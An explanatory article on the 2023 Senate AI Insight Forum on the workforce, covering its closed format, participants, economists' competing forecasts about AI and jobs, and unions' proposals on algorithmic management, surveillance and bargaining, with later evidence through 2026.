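# The Senate AI Insight Forum on AI and the Workforce, November 1, 2023

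## How the forum was called and run, June to November 2023

The Senate AI Insight Forum on AI and the Workforce was a closed two-hour meeting in Washington on November 1, 2023. Fifteen people from unions, companies, universities and think tanks told U.S. senators what they expected artificial intelligence to do to American jobs and what they thought Congress should do about it. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, hosted the meeting with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. These four senators, the AI Working Group, held nine such forums that autumn, and this was the third. In May 2024 they published policy recommendations, known as the roadmap, that drew on all nine.

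When the forum met, ChatGPT was not quite a year old. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, had made displacement a worry for office workers as well as factory workers. Displacement means losing a job or tasks to a machine, whether or not the worker finds other work. No transcript of the forum has surfaced, so any account of it has to rely on written statements, Schumer's prepared remarks and what participants said afterwards.

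### Why forums and not hearings

Schumer announced the series on June 21, 2023, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Half of the speech set out his aims, which he called the SAFE Innovation Framework: innovation first, then security, accountability, protection of the country's "foundations" (chiefly its elections) and explainability, meaning that users can find out why a system gave the answer it did. He put jobs under security. In the prepared text, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he moved straight from the danger of AI in the hands of foreign adversaries to the danger it posed to people living paycheck to paycheck.

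The other half was about procedure. At an ordinary committee hearing, the witnesses and senators read opening statements, and then each senator has five minutes for questions, often on a different issue from the previous senator's. Schumer argued that this was too slow and scattered for a technology that changed so fast and had so little existing law for Congress to build on. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, workers and skeptics to debate around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months." Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall, says Schumer* reports that he also complained in July that hearings revolve around the senators' own questions.

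A committee can seat fifteen people around a table in public, so the format did not require closed doors. Taking questions after his June speech, which CSIS (2023) transcribed, Schumer promised "an open process," though he seems to have meant open to many groups rather than to the public. The argument for privacy came later and was about candor. Speaking to reporters after the first forum in September, Schumer praised the participants for talking to each other "unvarnished," according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap uses the same word and describes the four senators as moderators who wanted experts to challenge one another.

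More than sixty-five senators attended the first forum, but the rules did not let them ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent," according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, the fullest running account of the series.

That first forum, on September 13, was a general discussion with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other well-known figures. The second, on October 24, dealt with innovation. Schumer had planned to hold all the forums in September and October, so by the end of October he was well behind, and he began to hold two in a day. On November 1 he held the workforce forum and, in the afternoon, one on "high impact" uses of AI such as lending and health care. Forums on elections and privacy followed on November 8, transparency and copyright on November 29,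 and catastrophic risk and national security on December 6.

### The week of the forum

On Monday, October 30, President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot create statutes or appropriate money. Axios reported on the morning of the forum that Schumer and his three colleagues had gone to the White House the day before to discuss legislation with Biden, and that Schumer had called the order a good start that Congress still had to follow with a law. In his remarks to the forum, Schumer credited the order with "important first steps" on job displacement, workers' rights and privacy.

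The forum took place on November 1, the same day the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit. The economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia pointed this out at the start of *Anton Korinek's statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (Korinek, 2023). He argued that safe systems were important but not enough, because governments also had to prepare for what advanced AI would do to work.

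On October 31, the day before the forum, the Senate labor committee's Subcommittee on Employment and Workplace Safety held an ordinary hearing on the same subject, chaired by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. The printed record, the Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024), shows that five senators attended. They heard four witnesses: the founder of a Black technology initiative in Tulsa, executives from the software company Workday and the consultancy Accenture, and an employment-technology lawyer. No union official or economist testified. Hickenlooper opened by explaining that he hoped to show there was "nothing to be afraid of." He then described the five-minute rounds.

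Schumer had a point about hearings, at least about this one. The forum had nearly four times as many speakers, with a much wider range of views. But that range came from the guest list, and the subcommittee could have invited the same people. The forum also left no public record comparable to the hearing's transcript, which includes the witnesses' written answers to a senator's follow-up questions.

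### Two hours in the Kennedy Caucus Room

According to a copy of the invitation that Axios saw, the forum's main purpose was to examine how the government could "bolster the domestic AI workforce" and ensure that AI benefited everyone. That wording leans toward training, but Schumer gave equal weight to job losses when he spoke to reporters the week before. He said the forum would discuss how to train people for the jobs AI created and what to do for people who lost jobs to it, The Hill reported.

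The participants met from 10:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building. Schumer and Young led the first hour, on risks to workers: job loss, workplace surveillance and other loss of what Schumer called "human power" at work. Schumer and Rounds led the second hour, on opportunities. Two hours split among fifteen speakers is eight minutes each, less any time the senators spent speaking. The afternoon forum was the same length and had one more speaker. Some of its participants told Miller they had felt rushed, although people could also speak more freely than at a hearing.

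Few senators seem to have heard much of the forum. Mostly staff came, because senators had to vote on amendments to a spending package that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023). One speaker estimated that about ten senators besides the hosts came to the afternoon session, but there is no such estimate for the morning.

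It is also uncertain how balanced the two-hour discussion was. The HR Policy Association, a group for large employers, wrote in its *Senate Insight Forum on AI and the Workforce* that the senators present focused more on opportunities than on possible job losses. Three of the four companies in the room belonged to the association, which may have influenced what it noticed. Still, its account is one of the few that describe the senators' part in the discussion.

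### Schumer's comparison with globalization

Schumer opened by saying that people were asking whether AI would take their jobs, and that they had every right to be concerned. His main evidence was globalization. Many people had welcomed it as a turning point for prosperity, he said in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), and it may well have increased wealth, but it eliminated millions of jobs and did lasting damage to local economies across the country. He said Congress had been "far too slow" to help, and he did not want it to make the same mistake with AI.

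He had used the same passage in June, but then he said "tens of millions" of American jobs had been lost to globalization, and in November he said "millions." He gave no source for either figure, but the second is far easier to defend. American manufacturing employment fell from a peak of just under 20 million in 1979 to about 13 million in 2023, and that fall includes jobs lost to machines as well as to imports.

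Someone who compares AI to globalization expects the country as a whole to gain and some people to lose badly, and will want to help those people early rather than slow the technology. Schumer appears to have reached that conclusion. According to the HR Policy Association, he acknowledged during the discussion the need for something like trade adjustment assistance, the federal program that pays for retraining and income support for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

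The parallel is weaker on who gets hurt. Import competition hit particular factories and the towns around them, while Schumer told the forum that AI would affect "every sector, everywhere." He named low-income workers, many of them from communities of color, but also people in banking, media and law. He expected AI to change many jobs without eliminating them. It would be harder for a program to determine whether workers lost their jobs to AI or to a bad year for business than to look for a surge in imports.

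### Who came

The roadmap's appendix has the official list of participants, and Miller's list has the same fifteen names.

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Unions | Claude Cummings Jr., president, Communications Workers of America (CWA); Austin Keyser, government affairs, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers; Bonnie Castillo, executive director, National Nurses United; Paul Schwalb, executive secretary-treasurer of the Washington local of UNITE HERE, the hospitality workers' union; Rachel Lyons, legislative director, United Food and Commercial Workers |
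| Companies | Allyson Knox, education policy, Microsoft; Arnab Chakraborty, senior managing director, Accenture; Chris Hyams, chief executive, Indeed, the job-search site; Michael Fraccaro, chief people officer, Mastercard |
| Academics | Daron Acemoglu, economist, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Anton Korinek, economist, University of Virginia; José-Marie Griffiths, president, Dakota State University |
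| Think tanks | Michael Strain, American Enterprise Institute (conservative-leaning); Patrick Gaspard, Center for American Progress (left-leaning); Robert Atkinson, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which works on technology policy |

Unions had a third of the seats, which was unusual for the series. By Miller's count, 13 of the 127 participants in the first seven forums came from unions, and five of them attended this one. The companies mostly came as users of AI or as sellers of services around it. Microsoft was the exception, and it sent its education policy director. Nobody was there to explain what the next generation of models would be able to do, although much of the disagreement about jobs depended on that.

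About a week before the forum, press reports said that the heads of JPMorgan and Visa would attend, and a FedScoop headline from before the meeting mentioned "big banks." Neither company is among the fifteen. Mastercard was the only financial firm, and its representative was its head of human resources. The reason the plan changed is not public.

Both lists of participants name Claude Cummings Jr., the CWA's president, as does the union's own news item, which its broadcasting arm carried as *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Advises Senate on AI Regulation Efforts*. But on the morning of the forum Axios expected Ameenah Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, to attend, and the union's written statement is hers (Salaam, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*). Most likely Cummings took the seat after Salaam had prepared the statement.

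### What survives of the discussion

The written statements are the best source. The roadmap's appendix links to fourteen of them, one for every participant except Cummings, for whom Salaam's statement stands in. They are good evidence of what each person or organization wanted senators to read, but weaker evidence of what anyone said in the room, because five dense pages are too long to read aloud in eight minutes. The texts of Schumer's opening and closing remarks also survive, but there is no recording to check them against.

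The official summary of the discussion is a single paragraph in the roadmap that attributes views to "many participants" or "some participants" without naming anyone. Atkinson published a livelier account the next day. ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023) lists ten claims he heard and rejected, including that unemployment could reach Great Depression levels, but it doesn't name the speakers either. One of the claims, that the tax code favors capital over workers, closely matches a passage in Acemoglu's written comments, so he may well have made it, but readers can only guess who made most of the others.

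Schumer told reporters afterwards that the speakers had urged senators to give workers a say and to avoid replacing employees completely with AI, according to the Washington Examiner. His account must have understated the disagreement, because Atkinson, one of the speakers, thought it would be a tragedy if the idea that AI should only complement workers became the norm. Without a transcript, there is no way to know whether anyone answered him, which senators were listening when he spoke, or whether anyone changed their mind. Nor is there a way to check the main justification for the forums, which was that people would argue more honestly in private.

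Schumer's remarks, the roadmap and the press all place the forum on November 1, but some of the written statements have different dates. Keyser's is dated October 30, two days before the forum. *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* (Acemoglu, 2023) is dated November 2, the day after, and MIT's page for the same text, *Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum* (2023), also puts his testimony on November 2. Most likely, the date in Acemoglu's text is a mistake that MIT copied. But he could also have finished the text after the meeting, so it may include later thoughts that the senators did not hear from him in person.

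## What speakers told senators about job losses

Five participants, all economists or heads of think tanks, forecast AI's effects on employment and pay in their written statements. All five expected some people to lose their jobs because of AI, but they disagreed about whether those people would find other work, how much that work would pay, and how much Congress had to do in advance.

### The argument from history

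Strain (2023) told senators that fears of technological unemployment, a lasting rise in the number of people who want work and cannot find it, were "overblown." He reasoned that a new tool lets workers produce more in an hour, which makes them more valuable to employers, who compete for them and bid up wages. Workers spend the extra income, and businesses have to hire more people to meet the demand. As evidence, he said the U.S. unemployment rate had not trended upward over five decades that brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. He added that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 did not exist in 1940.

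Strain did expect particular occupations to shrink. In 1970, American jobs were split fairly evenly among low-wage, middle-wage and high-wage occupations, but by the mid-2010s only about a quarter were middle-wage. He attributed the decline mostly to computers and robots. He still saw the change mainly as upward mobility, since the share of middle-income households fell largely because more households came to earn over $100,000. He recommended, as general principles, that policy encourage work and ease the disruption without giving up the technology's benefits.

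The unemployment rate, which Strain charted, is a weak test of his claim because it leaves out people who lost a job and stopped looking for another. Among American men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from about 96 percent in 1970 to about 89 percent in 2023, though technology is only one possible cause.

Atkinson (2023) accused the pessimists of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so jobs lost to machines are never replaced. He argued that automation's savings become higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that the people who benefit spend the money on goods and services that other people provide. American workers produced about seven times as much per hour as in 1900, and unemployment was no higher. He also said the Federal Reserve ensures full employment outside recessions.

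Atkinson gave an example of a forecast that went wrong. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University concluded that new technology put 47 percent of U.S. jobs at risk. According to Atkinson, they rated insurance underwriters as the most endangered and recreational therapists as the safest, but by the end of 2021 the number of underwriters had grown 16.4 percent and the number of recreational therapists had fallen 8.9 percent.

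Atkinson expected companies to adopt AI gradually, so few workers would lose their jobs in any one year, and he wanted Congress to speed up adoption. If an insurer automates its claims processing and cuts its staff by a tenth, he wrote, the workers who lose their jobs may suffer, but millions of customers pay slightly lower premiums. He therefore wanted Congress to help the workers instead of protecting the jobs. He called for more generous unemployment insurance, which Congress could finance by raising a federal tax on employers, and for letting people train without losing their benefits.

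Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, agreed that the economy had always created new jobs when machines took over old ones, but argued that people could do the new jobs only because they had abilities that machines lacked. Every new job, he argued, is a recombination of existing human abilities, so machines that acquired all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. If he is right, Strain's 60 percent figure is true but gives little reason to expect that people will be needed for the jobs created in the future.

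In his statement, Strain did not answer this beyond admitting that nobody knew how the technology would develop. Atkinson did, arguing that AI was "just software" and could not repair plumbing, fight a fire or teach children. He and Korinek therefore disagreed less about economics than about what AI would be able to do.

### Inequality and the tax on labor

Acemoglu worried more about pay than about the number of jobs. A worker's skill becomes less valuable when a machine takes over the worker's tasks, and more valuable when a machine helps the worker do harder ones. He called AI that helps in this way "pro-worker." An electrician, for example, could diagnose a rare fault with a tool that draws on thousands of similar cases. He thought companies were mostly building technology that takes over tasks instead. He estimated that robots, other automated machinery and software accounted for about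 50–70 percent of the increase in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States.

Atkinson rejected the claim that technology had caused inequality. In his reply for ITIF, he argued that if automation were the main driver, inequality would not have fallen in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity was growing fastest, and risen after 1980, when productivity grew less than half as fast. He also noted that the top 25 hedge fund managers earned $26 billion in 2021 for reasons unrelated to robots.

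Acemoglu's estimate concerns wage gaps between large groups of workers, so the hedge funds are irrelevant to it. The 1950s are a better objection, but Acemoglu wrote that companies in that period also created many new tasks for people and trained workers to do them, which offset the automation. Slow productivity growth after 1980 fits his account as well, since he thought much digital automation had replaced workers without producing much more. Atkinson's question shows that automation alone cannot explain inequality, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu's argument about the balance between automation and new tasks.

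They also disagreed about taxes. Acemoglu wrote that firms and workers together pay 25–30 percent in tax on labor, while firms and investors pay only about 5 percent on equipment and computers. Suppose a company can get a job done for $100, including tax, by either hiring someone or buying equipment. After tax, the worker keeps $70 to $75, while about $95 is left for the equipment and its owners. (This simplifies, because the tax on capital falls on the income it earns over several years.) The company pays the same total even though the equipment costs $20 to $25 more before tax. A company can therefore save money by automating even when the machine is the more expensive way to do the work before tax.

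Atkinson replied that the tax code favors workers because companies can deduct wages and training costs immediately but must spread deductions for machinery over years. He left out the payroll and income taxes on wages, which make up most of Acemoglu's figure. His description of the machinery deductions was also largely out of date, since in 2023 companies could deduct 80 percent of the cost of most equipment in the first year. Congress raised that to 100 percent in 2025.

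Acemoglu wanted Congress to tax labor and capital equally, by cutting payroll taxes, trimming deductions for capital or raising corporate taxes. Atkinson's proposal for unemployment insurance would work slightly against this because it raises a tax on employing people, though that tax is only about $42 a year for most workers. Acemoglu also proposed clearer property rights over data, limits on surveillance, and federal funding for pro-worker AI, perhaps through new "National Institutes of Computing."

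### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu's plan required somebody to decide which AI to fund, and this was its weak point. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) tried to make the idea more precise by sorting technologies into five types according to how they affect the value of human expertise.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
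|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Oximeter that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks, which electricians must learn to install | Rises |

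They considered only the last type unambiguously pro-worker. Like Strain, they cited the finding, from research Autor led, that about six in ten workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. They added, as Strain did not, that after 1980 automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

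The economist Joshua Gans responded that he still did not know what pro-worker AI was, and doubted that anyone could tell from the paper. Some of its examples support him. Acemoglu and his coauthors describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and they compare it with the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, but call the assistant potentially pro-worker because its designers intended it to support workers' autonomy. They admit that an employer might find it more profitable to use the assistant the way Amazon uses its app. A government agency that funded such a tool would have little control over how employers later used it.

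Some of the 2026 paper's nine policy proposals avoid this problem. Taxing labor and equipment equally would not require anyone to classify software. Neither would loosening licensing rules to let a nurse practitioner with good AI tools do more of the work that only doctors may do now.

### Wages if machines can do everything

Korinek made the most radical forecast. If AI can do a job as well as a person, he argued, employers will not pay a person much more than the AI costs to run. Say an analyst earns $50 an hour and an AI system can do the same work for $5. The analyst could keep the job only by accepting something close to $5, and that wage would fall as computing gets cheaper. Some jobs would still pay more, because customers prefer a human or because society wants humans to keep certain responsibilities, such as making laws. He doubted there would be enough of these jobs to hold up wages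 in general.

This is compatible with Strain's and Atkinson's claim that unemployment will not rise, because everyone who wanted a job might find one but earn too little to live on.

Korinek did not claim to know whether this would happen. He described three scenarios:

- AI follows the pattern of steam and electricity, automating some tasks and creating others.
- AI reaches human ability at all work in 20 years. He called this his baseline.
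- AI can do all cognitive work within 5 years, and office workers lose their jobs well before manual workers do.

He gave each a probability of "at least 10 percent," which leaves up to 70 percentage points unassigned. This forecast is vague but enough for his purpose. If AGI has at least a one-in-five chance of arriving within 20 years, and would bring "mass impoverishment" without reform, a plan that takes few resources is worth having.

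The plan began with a commission of AI experts and economists to study how well the safety net and the tax system would work in each scenario. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services would have 12 months to work out how to carry out the reforms that AGI might require. He also proposed a "seed" universal basic income. The government would start by paying everyone a token amount to get the payment system working, and payments would rise automatically if AI displaced workers on a large scale. He opposed a large basic income for now because existing programs help the poor at lower cost.

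Economists have since done some of the commission's work on their own. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyzes how different combinations of job displacement, inequality, faster productivity growth and a higher capital share would affect the federal debt.

Atkinson dismissed the suggestion that AGI could be five years away by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such predictions to seeing better car engines and concluding that warp drives were around the corner. Atkinson's footnote dates the quotation to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so it hardly settles what the systems of 2023 might lead to. Acemoglu doubted that AI would bring a huge productivity boom because he thought it could automate only some of the tasks that people do, and people already did many of those quite well.

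### Gaspard and the Great Depression

In *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Gaspard (2023) relied on two forecasts. Goldman Sachs had projected that AI automation could affect 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, and McKinsey had projected that generative AI and other technologies could automate 30 percent of the hours Americans worked by 2030. He called McKinsey's figure "close in scope" to the Great Depression, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed.

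The two numbers measure different things. An unemployed person has lost all of their hours, while automated hours are spread across many people's jobs. If machines took over 30 percent of everyone's work and no new work replaced it, a 40-hour week could shrink to 28 hours without anyone losing their job. The comparison works only if employers lay off workers in proportion to the automated hours and those workers find no other work. Goldman's figure of 300 million also needs careful interpretation. Nelson (2023), in her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, told senators a week earlier that the study also suggested that AI could complement jobs or create them.

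Atkinson wrote that terrible fiscal and monetary policy had caused the long unemployment of the 1930s. Gaspard had already conceded that the causes were different and was more interested in the remedy. In 1938 Congress established the 40-hour week, partly to get employers to spread work over more people. Gaspard wanted to do something similar through paid leave, wider overtime rules and perhaps a four-day week.

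He also wanted to expand work-sharing. A company with five employees and a fifth less work would ordinarily lay off one of them. Under work-sharing, all five work four days a week, and the state pays each a fifth of a week's unemployment benefit. Only about half the states had active programs during the pandemic, even though the federal government was paying for the benefits. Work-sharing makes sense when the lost work is likely to come back. If the work is permanently lost to AI, the program keeps people in shrinking jobs, and Atkinson could reasonably have accused Gaspard of assuming there is a fixed amount of work to divide up.

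Gaspard proposed a job guarantee for the places hit hardest by AI, with the federal government as the employer of last resort. He thought this far better than a universal basic income. He argued that cash could not replace the dignity of work or the prospect of earning more over time, and that politicians might use it as an excuse to cut other programs. Korinek's token payment would be too small to live on, so it would not be a substitute for work, but politicians could still use it to justify cuts. Brookings describes a compromise that its researcher Mark Muro has suggested in testimony: temporary income support for displaced workers while they move to new jobs.

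### Young workers since 2023

Three years later there is some evidence, and it is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After controlling for company-wide changes, it found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them, the distinction Acemoglu asked senators to care about.

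Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in government survey data. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

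Both findings can be true. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France. Companies hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI heavily and other companies.

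This may be why few Americans think they have lost a job to AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers cannot know about jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

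So far Strain and Atkinson have been right that AI would not cause mass unemployment. They were less prepared for losses concentrated among people starting their careers. Atkinson's proposals in particular do little for these people, because unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover someone who has never had a job.

### Pay and productivity

Strain's argument requires productivity to rise and workers to share in the gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth is respectable, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years and far below the boom some people expected from AI.

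Labor's share of U.S. national income fell from 58 percent in 1981 to 52 percent in 2016, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, and it has kept falling. The International Business Times reported in December that, on a similar measure, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since 1929.

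Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts both suggest that labor's share of income will fall. But the decline began decades before generative AI, and neither figure isolates the technology's effect. A smaller share also does not necessarily mean lower wages, since total income has grown.

### How long a task AI can complete

The evidence on AI's abilities has changed far more than the evidence on jobs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

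ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time stayed within 10 percent in every variation he tried. The task lengths were less certain. They could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Models are worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This supports Acemoglu and colleagues' February 2026 argument that AGI was still distant. They thought AI would usually do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because it has to be nearly flawless to work alone but not to advise. A model that fails half the time on a 27-hour task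 is not ready to work alone. But if the trend continues, models will soon be reliable on tasks of that length, and the argument will apply to less and less office work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace. He calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's trend gave task lengths 33 times those AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times those it could handle inside Google. This gap is probably the best support for Atkinson's prediction of gradual change, but it may not last. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, about 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

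## What unions and employers asked for: worker protections and training

The five unions at the forum wrote more about software that already directed their members' work than about jobs AI might eliminate. UNITE HERE (2023), which represents almost 300,000 hospitality workers, asked more than a hundred hotel housekeepers to record their daily assignments. One of them had 11 rooms to clean, five on one floor and six on another, and could have finished one floor before starting the other. The hotel's software sent her back and forth between the floors four times and across wings three more times, with a cart that can weigh several hundred pounds.

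### Orders and suggestions

Before hotels had this software, a housekeeper got a list of rooms in the morning and chose what order to clean them in. Housekeepers typically alternated between checkout rooms, which need fresh linen and a deep cleaning, and easier rooms where the guest was staying another night. The union found cases where the software put most of the hard rooms first. It blamed managers as well as programmers, because managers choose the settings.

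UNITE HERE used the term "algorithmic management" for software that gives orders workers have to follow. It wanted "algorithmic guidance" instead, where the software suggests what to do, explains why, and leaves the worker free to change the plan. The same program can often do either, so Congress wouldn't have to decide which products are good for workers. But a suggestion is effectively an order if managers punish workers for ignoring it, so the right to override the software needs protection. The union relied on contracts for that protection. By 2023, more than half its members had contracts that required employers to negotiate over new technology, in several cases after a strike or the threat of one.

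The union used the housekeeper's day as an example. It did not report how common such days were or discuss whether the hotel had a reason for the sequence, such as guests arriving early.

It asked Congress to do four things:

- Pass the PRO Act, so that more workers could bargain over technology.
- Have a government agency certify that software used to hire, evaluate or fire people complies with civil rights and employment law, and leave the final decision to a person.
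- Adopt policies that involve workers in designing technology. For housekeepers, this might produce affordable self-propelled carts or a device that lifts mattresses.
- Fund training centers that unions and employers run together.

### The nurses' burden of proof

National Nurses United, a union of nearly 225,000 registered nurses, wanted the strictest rules. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Castillo (2023) asked Congress to follow the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a threat to health even if science has not fully established the harm. Before an AI system was used, developers and hospitals would have to prove that it was safe and effective for the particular patients and staff involved. Medicare's regulators would require hospitals to bargain with unions over any use of AI, and nurses would gain a legal right to bargain over whether to adopt it.

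Castillo also wanted nurses to have a legal right to override AI. She wrote that AI companies and hospitals limit what clinicians can learn about how the software works, yet hold them liable for any harm because they can reject its advice. She wanted developers and employers to be liable instead. She asked Congress to ban employers from monitoring nurses' own devices, tracking nurses off duty, or disciplining them based on data from AI surveillance.

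Her best evidence concerned a warning system that missed 67 percent of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The figure comes from a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in which Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a prediction model from the records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The study is a good argument for independent testing before use, but it does not show that the model harmed anyone, since doctors and nurses were also watching the patients and could recognize sepsis without an alert.

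Castillo also cited four deaths that the Department of Veterans Affairs had linked to its electronic records system, made by Cerner. These deaths are much weaker evidence about AI, because a records system can lose orders, prescriptions and appointments without using AI.

The nurses' demand was less radical than it may sound, because medicine already puts the burden of proof on drug companies. But Castillo also wrote that no AI could be tuned well enough to choose the right treatment for an individual patient. If that is her standard, no system could pass, however good its results. And if a system does work, patients it would have saved may die while it is held back.

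### Call centers, grocery stores and power lines

Salaam had broader evidence from a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 call-center workers, all members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which the union conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most said that tools giving automatic feedback on their calls had made their stress worse, but tools that helped them find product and customer information improved job satisfaction. The survey covered only union members and relied on their own reports, but the mixed result makes it more believable, since people who disliked AI in general would have complained about both kinds of tools.

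Accenture (2023) described the same job from the employer's side. It divided customer service into 13 tasks and concluded that AI could fully automate four and help with five. One of these tasks is writing a summary after each call. If AI writes it, the agent can take the next call sooner but may lose the only pause between difficult customers. CWA contracts guarantee time between calls partly for this kind of paperwork. Even if Accenture and the union agreed on how much time the software saves, they could disagree about whether that time should go to the employer or the agent.

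Salaam wanted Congress to ban abusive surveillance, limit the data employers collect, and let people appeal an AI system's decisions to a human. Cummings made these requests in person, according to NABET-CWA.

Grocery workers had more trouble with older technology. *Statement of Rachel Lyons* (Lyons, 2023) asked for a minimum number of staff per self-checkout machine, predictable schedules, and laws requiring shops to accept cash. Lyons described a payroll system at the supermarket chain Kroger that left some workers unpaid for weeks. Like the veterans' records system, it shows the danger of bad software more than of AI. She believed local managers could once correct such mistakes, but workers now had to wait for courts and arbitrators.

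Lyons also asked whether Congress should go further by taxing AI that harms jobs, setting a minimum number of jobs per employer, or making companies keep paying payroll tax on each job they eliminate with AI. The payroll tax idea would reduce the tax advantage that machines have over workers, which Acemoglu criticized. But someone would have to determine which jobs a company had cut because of AI, and the company would have an incentive to give another explanation.

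The electrical workers were the most optimistic. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum*, Keyser (2023) expected his union to gain hundreds of thousands of members within a decade, mainly because of federal spending on infrastructure, clean energy and chip factories. He thought AI might fully automate routine jobs such as bending conduit, but data centers would need electricians. He still wanted stronger bargaining laws so that unions could negotiate limits on intrusive monitoring and automated decisions.

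### How far bargaining reaches

All five unions wanted Congress to strengthen workers' bargaining power. Ben Begleiter, UNITE HERE's deputy research director, told Miller that union representation was the best and perhaps only way to give workers a say in decisions about technology. In 2023, only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union.

The PRO Act is meant to raise that number by introducing fines for employers who violate workers' right to organize and by treating many gig workers as employees under labor law, which would let them form unions. As an example of why penalties might matter, Salaam cited the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after their union election became official, then withdrew the chatbot when it gave inappropriate answers. The House passed the PRO Act in 2021 with only five Republican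 votes, and it stalled in the Senate, so it was an unlikely basis for a bipartisan plan.

Atkinson did not discuss unions in his statement, but he told Axios that policy should support AI that replaces workers as well as AI that complements them, because productivity growth depended on it. His comment appears in ITIF's *Inside Schumer's Workforce and High Impact AI Forums* (2023). UNITE HERE wrote that it did not oppose new technology "out of hand."

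These positions are closer than they look, because a duty to bargain does not give the union a veto. Salaam wanted AI to be a mandatory subject of bargaining, which means an employer has to negotiate about it in good faith. If talks deadlock, the employer can generally go ahead with its last offer, and the union's remaining option is to strike. Lyons's staffing rule for self-checkout, by contrast, would preserve jobs by law even where customers and the company would both prefer machines, which is what Atkinson objected to.

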